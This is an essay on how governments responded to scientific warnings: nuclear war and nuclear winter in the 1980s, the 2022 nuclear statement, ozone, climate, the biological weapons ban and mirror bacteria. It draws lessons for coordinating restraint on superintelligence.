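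*The Day After* may have made the danger of nuclear war more vivid to Ronald Reagan, who wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". But the entry also shows him reaching a conclusion he already held, that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war.

The new element came from learning about the other side. In 1981 the KGB began a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a surprise attack. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and some Soviet aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, reported that Moscow's fears were real, and the British passed this on.

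Historians still argue about how frightened Soviet leaders were. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that they did not think war was close. A presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and concluded, in a report declassified in 2015, that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a "hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles has since found little sign of panic among top leaders in eastern European archives.

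Reagan came to believe that the Soviets were afraid, which matters more for his part in the story than whether they panicked. On 18 November 1983, a week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that somebody ought to tell them no one intended it. In his memoirs he recalled being surprised that many people at the top of the Soviet government truly feared an American first strike. He had assumed they knew he would never start a war. He had been wrong at the second level of common knowledge, about what the other side thought of him, and he corrected his mistake.

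The political scientist Beth Fischer believes that this change of mind explains the conciliatory speech of January 1984. But Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, recalled that Reagan had always planned to negotiate once he had rebuilt America's forces. Reagan was also about to run for re-election in a country that had just watched a nuclear attack on Kansas depicted on television. His diary supports Fischer on at least one point, because it shows that he wanted to reassure Moscow before his advisers had finished the speech. In the speech, he repeated his sentence about nuclear war, this time addressing the Soviet people directly, but Soviet leaders were not reassured and treated it as propaganda.

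### Nuclear winter in two capitals

Nuclear winter is the nuclear danger that most resembles the one people now fear from superintelligence. Smoke from burning cities would block the sun, chill the ground and ruin harvests around the world. Even a country that destroyed every enemy missile in a first strike would starve. Leaders who believed this would have expected a successful attack to be as bad for their country as a failed one.

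American and Soviet scientists predicted nuclear winter at almost the same time. An American group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan used a simple model of a single column of air. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov in Moscow were the first to use a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere. Their model was crude, with only two layers, but when they added 150 million tonnes of smoke, about what a third of the two arsenals would produce, simulated temperatures on land fell far below freezing (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023, *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*). At the Washington conference, scientists from both countries discussed the results over a satellite link in front of an audience, a rare public exchange between rivals about a scientific warning.

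Their agreement was less independent than it looked, since Aleksandrov had worked in the United States and built his model on American code. Suspicious people in Washington could also point out that Moscow was happy to publicise anything that embarrassed Reagan's arms build-up. Politics had influenced the research too. *Nuclear winter*, a study of the science and its politics, observes that the peace movement and the mood of the time had helped make the subject a research priority.

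Robock and colleagues think the theory of nuclear winter helped to end the arms race, and they quote Reagan and Gorbachev in support. Reagan told the *New York Times* in February 1985 that a great many reputable scientists believed a nuclear war would have no winner, because "we would wipe out the earth as we know it". Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. According to *Smithsonian Magazine*, he also mentioned Sagan's influence when he met Reagan in 1988.

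These accounts come from people with a stake in them. Alan Robock worked on nuclear winter in the 1980s and would naturally like to have helped prevent a nuclear war. Gorbachev was speaking nearly a decade after losing power, when it suited him to remember acting on principle. Reagan took nuclear winter seriously, but he thought it supported his planned missile shield.

Historians have mostly doubted that the theory of nuclear winter changed policy much. Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history, found the theory plausible but its effect on policy small. According to a review by the historian William Knoblauch (2014), Badash argued that the Reagan administration made the theory part of its case for deterrence and the missile shield. In March 1985 the Pentagon told Congress that nuclear winter might well be real but required no change of strategy. This precedent suggests that leaders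 can accept a warning without drawing the conclusion intended by those who issued it.

Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, gives the nuclear winter theory more credit, particularly in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government used the theory against the Americans abroad but kept quiet about it at home. When a small independent peace group in Moscow began to publicise it, the authorities put one member, Vladimir Brodsky, on trial for "aggravated hooliganism". Two governments can therefore both know that a danger is real while one of them punishes its citizens for discussing it. According to Knoblauch, Rubinson concludes that nuclear winter may have given Gorbachev one more reason to cut military spending that he could not afford.

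The theory also included a danger threshold. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reported that Sagan argued nuclear winter was very unlikely if the world had fewer than about 1,000 weapons, and called for cuts below that level. At the time there were more than 60,000. In 1986 two American climate scientists, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, published milder results and denied that there was any sharp threshold. Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes a fierce debate that lasted for the rest of the decade. In later models, fewer weapons were enough to cause dangerous cooling. Robock's group calculated in 2007 that a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs dropped on cities would cool the planet by more than a degree.

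Neither superpower adopted Sagan's number or any other based on the climate. The limits they did agree on were counts of missiles and launchers that satellites and inspectors could see. This matches the laboratory results, in which people could not coordinate around a threshold when nobody knew where it was.

### From the sentence to the treaty

In Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev issued a joint statement that included Reagan's sentence "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." They also agreed that neither side would seek military superiority. The idea that nuclear war was unwinnable was not new, since Leonid Brezhnev had said in 1981 that only a madman could hope to win one. But each government could now quote to the other a statement they had published together.

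After Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, their governments went on arguing for two years. The Soviets feared that an American missile shield would let the United States strike first and then block any surviving Soviet missiles fired in return, and the declaration could not remove that fear. The Reykjavik talks broke down over the shield in October 1986 even though both leaders were ready in principle to abolish nuclear weapons, so shared fear of nuclear war was not enough to secure an agreement there.

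The deadlock ended on 28 February 1987, when Gorbachev agreed to treat intermediate-range missiles separately from the shield. Before Reykjavik, according to notes taken by his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, he had told colleagues that without agreements the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race it was bound to lose, because it was already at the limit of what it could do. The Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 had also shown him how badly Soviet institutions coped with one burning reactor. He had a strong military reason to want the American missiles in West Germany gone as well, since they could reach Soviet targets within about ten minutes.

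Chernyaev also recalled that Gorbachev had become convinced nobody would attack the Soviet Union even if it disarmed completely. If so, the meetings with Reagan did matter, because a leader who still expected an American first strike would have found it much harder to save money by giving up missiles, however poor his country was. The shared danger on its own explains little here, because both men had feared nuclear war for years. Their judgements of each other's intentions did change, and by February 1987 that had taken two summits, many letters and the replacement of most of the old Soviet leadership.

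The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy every ground-launched missile with a range of between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had scrapped 2,692 of them, more than two-thirds Soviet. Inspectors from each side lived for years outside a missile factory on the other's territory. Reagan had quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" to Gorbachev until it became something of a joke between them. The missiles carried only a small percentage of the world's warheads, but each government had to give up some secrecy to allow the inspections, which made them better evidence of its intentions than speeches had been.

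### The same sentence in 2022

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States affirmed in a joint statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. Three days later Vladimir Putin publicly ordered his nuclear forces onto higher alert, and over the following months he and his officials hinted repeatedly that they might use nuclear weapons.

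Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not violate the wording of the statement, because the five had promised to avoid war between nuclear-armed states and Ukraine had given up the Soviet weapons on its soil in the 1990s. Putin could believe every word of the sentence and still invade. The shared fear of nuclear war may even have helped him. Joe Biden refused to send American troops or planes to defend Ukraine because he thought that fighting Russia directly could lead to a third world war. When both sides know that both dread the same catastrophe, the one more willing to take risks can exploit the other's caution.

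The sentence may have had some effect on nuclear use. In the autumn of 2022, with Russian troops retreating, American officials seriously feared that Putin would use a nuclear weapon, and they warned Moscow privately. Xi Jinping publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons, and the G20 countries, including Russia, called both inadmissible. Because Putin had signed the January statement, he was in a weaker position to complain, and Beijing found it easier to object to something its partner had already renounced. But American threats, the risk of losing China's support and the doubtful military value of a nuclear weapon on the battlefield also gave him reasons to hold back. Nobody outside the Kremlin can say which of these factors mattered, and the wording of the statement was probably among the least important.

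The sentence did not preserve the treaties either. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, had its last inspections in 2020. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, which removed the last binding limits on the two largest arsenals. China, which never accepted such limits, has been building warheads quickly. Rendall and colleagues blame complacency for part of this. Governments have gone so long without a nuclear war that they behave as if deterrence will always work.

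Countries without nuclear weapons have responded differently to the same science. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences at which researchers explained that a nuclear war could starve people in distant countries that had no part in it. Many diplomats were hearing this for the first time, according to Robock and colleagues, who gave some of the talks. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and by 2023, 68 had ratified it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Together they still have more than 12,000 warheads, about a sixth of the 1986 peak and far more than the 1,000 that Sagan thought the world could safely keep.

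## Ozone, climate and biology as tests of scientific warnings

Leaders had seen pictures of Hiroshima before the superpowers began to negotiate over nuclear weapons, but superintelligence does not yet exist, so a leader who fears it has to rely on what scientists say. Governments have been in a similar position over the ozone layer, the climate and a kind of bacterium that does not yet exist. They have also banned biological weapons, which few of those who signed the ban had ever seen in use. The four questions from the nuclear cases apply here too: who knew of the danger, what made that knowledge public, what changed afterwards and what else could explain the change.

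### Ozone: a hole without a proven cause

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this ozone was being destroyed by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. CFCs are so stable that they drift up unchanged until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases their chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, soon loses it in another reaction and can then react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

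Nobody had yet measured any such loss, but the hypothesis was enough for the United States to ban most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did much the same. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that the world would eventually lose about 16 per cent of its ozone, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, promising research and monitoring. Many people were disappointed that it did not limit CFCs, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*.

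The governments also agreed to resume talks, aiming for a binding treaty in 1987. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), which draws on a book by the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, describes how they planned to hold a workshop first, to reach "a more common understanding" of the science and of what controls would cost. European industry opposed the idea. Starting with a workshop was sensible because rivals learn more by comparing their evidence than by comparing only their conclusions.

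Two months after the Vienna meeting, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the mid-1970s. NASA then produced satellite images of the ozone hole. Pawan Bhartia, a NASA scientist who presented one of them in 1985, told the journalist Kuthunur that people "only had to look at a picture" to see the atmospheric chemistry. The images ran in newspapers and on television around the world, so an official in any capital could assume officials elsewhere had seen them too.

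The pictures did not show what had caused the hole. The 1985 report could only suggest that CFCs were to blame, although *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (National Security Archive, 2024) states that it found this. Existing models had not predicted a hole because they left out reactions on the ice in polar clouds (described in Burgess, *Benchmarks*, 2015). Some scientists thought that unusual winds or solar activity might be responsible. In August and September 1987, NASA flew a converted spy plane into the hole and found that ozone fell sharply where a chlorine compound rose. It announced the results at the end of September, two weeks after delegates signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September.

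When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, they had a good theory, but not proof, that CFCs would slowly thin the ozone layer everywhere. The theory had not predicted the alarming hole found over Antarctica. Benedick later wrote that the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their discussions because nobody had established its cause. It may still have influenced ministers through press coverage, and IISD credits it with spurring governments to adopt the controls they had avoided at Vienna.

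### Why restraint was cheap

The American government had strong reasons to act even without the hole. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would cost the country about 21 billion dollars and bring benefits of about 3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about 1.4 trillion. These figures cover more than a century and put a price on lives, so they are very rough. But the costs would have had to be about 65 times as high to outweigh the benefits of acting alone.

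On those numbers, the United States should have cut CFCs whatever anyone else did. It didn't need to know what Soviet or European leaders believed, so we can learn little about common knowledge from its conduct. Some officials in Washington still resisted, and the Interior Secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead. Ronald Reagan overruled them. He had recently had skin cancers removed from his nose, though nobody can say how much that influenced him.

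Industry had also changed its position. DuPont, the largest producer, had mostly stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could sell substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them, and the main American industry group backed international limits. The companies expected American rules in any case and wanted their European competitors to face the same ones. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue. For many uses, cheap substitutes did not yet exist in 1987, although they are often given as the reason for the treaty's success. The treaty itself gave companies a reason to develop them.

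Negotiators set the limit by bargaining, and no scientist had calculated that a 50 per cent cut was safe. The American alternate chief negotiator recalled in an interview with ADST, an oral-history archive of US diplomacy, that Benedick spent most of the last session in a back room arguing over the percentage cut and the deadline. Those two numbers then went into blanks in the draft. The Americans had wanted cuts of about 95 per cent and the Europeans little more than a freeze, and they settled on 50 per cent by the end of the 1990s.

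The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Montreal Protocol* includes 24 countries and the European Economic Community among the treaty's initial signatories. They agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as more countries joined. India and China did not join at first because switching to substitutes was expensive, according to EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer*. Both joined in the early 1990s, after richer members set up a fund to help pay for the change. The trade rules and the fund gave governments that doubted the science other reasons to comply.

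Governments could also tighten the limits as they learned more. In 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought that forward to 1996 for rich countries. The hole kept growing for nearly twenty years after the treaty because CFCs last for decades in the air, so anyone judging the treaty by the hole's size would have thought it was failing. Burgess reports that at its largest, in 2006, the hole covered an average of 27 million square kilometres, about the area of North America. It was not until 2016 that a study found it was already recovering, according to Physics Today's *Montreal Protocol*.

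Measuring the air also helps to expose cheating. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although every country had reported ending production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. Other countries could not detect a secret AI training run this way.

### Climate: a limit that everyone accepted

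Climate diplomats agreed on a numerical limit for warming. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus suggested, as a rough first guess, that warming of more than 2 degrees Celsius would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. European Union ministers adopted 2 degrees as their limit in 1996. The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 attributed it to "the scientific view", and governments took it up again at Cancún a year later. The 2015 Paris Agreement called for keeping warming well below 2 degrees and trying to limit it to 1.5.

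Scientists broadly agree that dangerous climate thresholds exist, but not on where they lie. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that there is no scientific view that danger begins at 2 degrees of warming. One well-known estimate put the limit for preserving the great ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The atmosphere passed the lower figure in the late 1980s and is now above 420, so nobody knows whether it has already crossed the threshold.

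Different dangers also begin at different temperatures. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches, 2023) treats 4 degrees of warming as a rough threshold above which the collapse of societies worldwide becomes a serious concern. The Maldives and other coral islands could become uninhabitable at a little over 2 degrees, because waves would repeatedly flood their supplies of fresh water. A government that accepts 2 degrees as the limit has therefore chosen which losses it will try to prevent. Governments have kept that limit mainly because it is a round, familiar number and none of them wants to renegotiate it.

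Climate change has come closer than most dangers to being common knowledge among governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has published major reviews since 1990, and government delegates meet in the same room to approve each summary for policymakers line by line. Neither American nor Chinese officials can deny knowing what the other side has read, and both sides have formally accepted the wording.

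Emissions rose anyway. According to the UN Environment Programme's report of November 2025, the world released the equivalent of 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, 2.3 per cent more than the year before and about 50 per cent more than in 1990. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that the average global temperature was about 1.55°C above its late nineteenth-century level in 2024 and about 1.44°C above it in 2025. The Paris limits refer to averages over decades, so one hot year does not breach them, but the long-term average is now close to 1.5°C.

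Under the Paris Agreement, each country sets its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it. The same UN report estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5 degrees this century if every country kept its pledge in full, and by about 2.8 degrees under the policies in force. Much like players in the threshold experiments, countries have promised too little to reach the goal and are doing less than they promised.

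Warming also builds up gradually, and no single country controls it. The IPCC's central estimate is that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds about 0.45°C. A country that emits 300 million tonnes a year, roughly as much as Britain, adds just over one ten-thousandth of a degree annually. Its voters pay for its emissions cuts, while nearly all the benefit goes to people in other countries. In a race to superintelligence, by contrast, one large power's restraint could matter a great deal.

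Money explains much of the contrast with ozone. Nordhaus and a colleague estimated that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emissions targets for rich countries, would have cost the United States about 325 billion dollars and brought it about 12 billion in benefits. Such estimates depend heavily on how much weight economists give future generations, and later studies have found much greater harm from warming. But American senators had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the economy, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. In January 2026 it left the Paris Agreement for the second time and announced that it would also leave the underlying 1992 climate convention.

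The limit did some good. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, forecasters expected existing policies to lead to 3 to 3.5 degrees of warming. The outlook has improved since then, partly because solar and wind power became cheaper. Steel and colleagues attribute the lower prices largely to government policies that encouraged people to use solar and wind. They argue that climate change is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, because one country's investment makes clean energy cheaper for everyone and may eventually make it cheaper than fossil fuel. Some governments paid for solar panels partly out of fear of warming, but others wanted factories or less imported gas. In AI, the equivalent would be narrower systems that delivered most of the medical and economic benefits people expect from superintelligence, so that a state would give up less by not building superintelligence.

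### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

A biological weapons programme is easier to hide than carbon emissions because it can fit in a few buildings. In November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons completely, without waiting for other countries, and would keep only defensive research. His advisers doubted that the weapons were much use in battle and feared that American work on them would show poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it lost little by giving up biological ones. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

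The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and the Soviet Union was one of the three governments responsible for it, along with Britain and the United States. The treaty did not provide for inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

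Soviet leaders expanded their programme almost at once. From about 1973 they built a network of laboratories and factories hidden behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which at its height employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist there who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying about having stopped. Nixon had publicly announced the end of the American programme and destroyed weapons, but he had not let Soviet inspectors confirm that none were left.

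In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth within a year but could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists found the official story plausible. The outside world learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

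Years without an accusation had therefore been poor evidence of compliance. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival is cheating, and that spies would have only a 2 per cent chance of catching a cheat in any given year. After ten years with no discovery, the leader should still put the chance of cheating at 26 per cent. If inspectors had a 30 per cent chance of catching a cheat each year, ten clean years should lower the estimate to about 1 per cent.

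Inspecting biological facilities is hard because the same tanks can grow a vaccine or a weapon. Diplomats spent six years negotiating an inspection system, and the United States rejected the result in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would miss violations and learn companies' secrets. A ban on certain kinds of AI research would raise similar problems, but a limit on large training runs would be easier to check.

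Almost every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which created a stigma that keeps governments from openly defending having such weapons. But that stigma also gave Soviet leaders a reason to hide their programme more carefully.

### Mirror bacteria: a warning before anyone has built one

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make the opposite forms, some of which could become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror life form would be made entirely of these mirror molecules. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse every molecule at once, but scientists might be able to build one in a laboratory.

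In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries, including China and the United States, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) sets out their reasoning. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria both recognise natural bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules. Mirror bacteria might escape both, infect people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water with little to stop them. Most antibiotics would not work against them. Doctors might develop new drugs for people, but treating every affected species would probably be impossible.

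The warning about mirror life is the closest recent parallel to the claim about superintelligence. In both cases, the danger comes from something that does not yet exist and would also harm the country that made it, and the first failure might be irreversible. The evidence for both is also indirect. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the 300-page report behind the warning, because nobody knows how a mirror organism would spread or how deadly it would be.

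Earlier warnings had achieved very little. In *Mirror Image Biology* (2025), James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a group that several of the 2024 authors helped to start, quotes warnings from 1992 and 2010. According to the 1992 warning, a letter in *Science*, mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation still gave researchers three million dollars to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells".

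The 2024 warning carried more weight partly because its signatories included the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, who had hoped to help create mirror life and now argued that nobody should. Warnings from competitors or campaigners are easy to dismiss, but these scientists were giving up an ambition of their own. The equivalent in AI would be for company heads to stop building the systems they warn about, which the executives who called for a slower pace in 2026 did not do.

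### What institutions did next

The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders confirmed they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Britain's main public research funder only listed mirror biology among subjects open to misuse. At a January 2025 meeting chaired by the British government's chief scientific adviser, experts urged regulators to treat mirror molecules separately from anything able to copy itself, so that rules would not block useful medicines. The notes, published in the UK Government's *Mirror life* (2025), stress that they are not government policy.

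China and the United States have also come close to a shared position, though not officially. In February, NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, issued a joint statement with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, which has close ties to the Chinese government. The statement called for national and international frameworks, "reaffirming the shared view that such organisms should never be created". No comparable pair of organisations is known to have said that superintelligence should never be created.

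Issued in July, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that would make a biological agent more harmful, including, according to a footnote, creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work could lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy does not bind a company or individual using private money, and according to another footnote, binding them would take new legislation. It also generally allows work done only on computers. No government appears to have made creating mirror life a crime.

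The footnote was also easy to miss. The government released the policy on 28 July. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) appeared three days later and stated that governments had "not yet articulated policy responses", though it was probably finished before the release. Even so, a rule that specialists can overlook does little to show a rival government what the United States has decided.

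The agreement is also less broad than the number of statements suggests. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested the US National Academies workshop at which Smith spoke, and *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) lists several other meetings that the fund supported or planned to help organise. This is a reasonable way to spread a warning, but a suspicious government could say that it had heard from the same group repeatedly.

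So far, holding back from creating mirror life has required almost no sacrifice. No company has promised its investors a mirror bacterium, and no general believes that his country will lose a war without one. WHO sees few benefits in mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity, and thinks that chemists could make enough mirror molecules for medicine without it. WHO also says the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away, although BBC Science Focus reports that some experts worry somebody could make a mirror cell in the not-too-distant future.

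Governments will have to give up more if they try to stop the work earlier. Some scientists would stop it before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome would be a large step towards a living mirror cell, but it could make mirror drugs more cheaply. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in Hangzhou has built mirror enzymes and is working towards a mirror ribosome, has argued against stopping research on mirror molecules. A ban at that point would severely restrict one of China's leading laboratories, and Chinese officials might see it as an attempt to hold their country back, as state newspapers did when American executives proposed slowing AI.

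With mirror life, waiting for a clearer sign of danger could be worse. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarises a RAND report, warns that there are few reliable early signs and that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. The RAND researchers want the United States to work with China from the start, and think secrecy would be impractical and destabilising. They also expect that some scientists may try to create mirror life anyway, because they doubt the danger or believe they can control it.

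### The four cases compared

| Case | Visibility of the danger | Certainty of the threshold | Cost of restraint | Ability to check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Hidden until 1985, then plain in satellite images | Low; governments bargained over a percentage | Low, and lower once substitutes arrived | Good, because the air reveals cheating within a few years | Near-complete phase-out, after repeated tightening |
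| Climate | Gradual, and clearer each decade | Low; 2 degrees is a convention | High, but falling | Fairly good for large emitters | Slower warming than once expected, but emissions still rising in 2024 |
| Biological weapons | Low, since states rarely used them | The treaty drew a clear line, but no natural threshold was involved | Low for a nuclear power | Poor | The United States disarmed while the Soviet Union secretly expanded |
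| Mirror bacteria | None, since nobody has built one | Clear for a living cell, disputed for the steps before it | Low so far | Poor for small or private laboratories | No mirror organism reported, but no real test yet |

The cost of restraint seems to have mattered more than certainty about the threshold, because ozone negotiators succeeded without a threshold, while climate negotiators agreed on a number and fell short. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that low cost is not enough when each side suspects the other and neither can check. Restraint on advanced AI would be costly, as it is for climate change, and could become as hard to verify as it is for biological weapons if dangerous systems come to need less computing power. But four cases are too few to separate the causes, and these four are not a representative sample.

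People who write about warnings tend to choose famous ones, and a warning that led governments to act, as the one about the ozone layer did, is more likely to become famous than one they ignored. Suppose that governments act in time on 20 out of every 100 serious warnings, and that historians remember 80 per cent of the successes but only 20 per cent of the failures. They would remember 16 of each and conclude that warnings work half the time, when the true rate is 20 per cent. Climate change is a famous failure, but many others are less well known. For example, doctors warned in the 1920s that lead in petrol would poison people, yet drivers in the last country to allow leaded petrol could still buy it in 2021.
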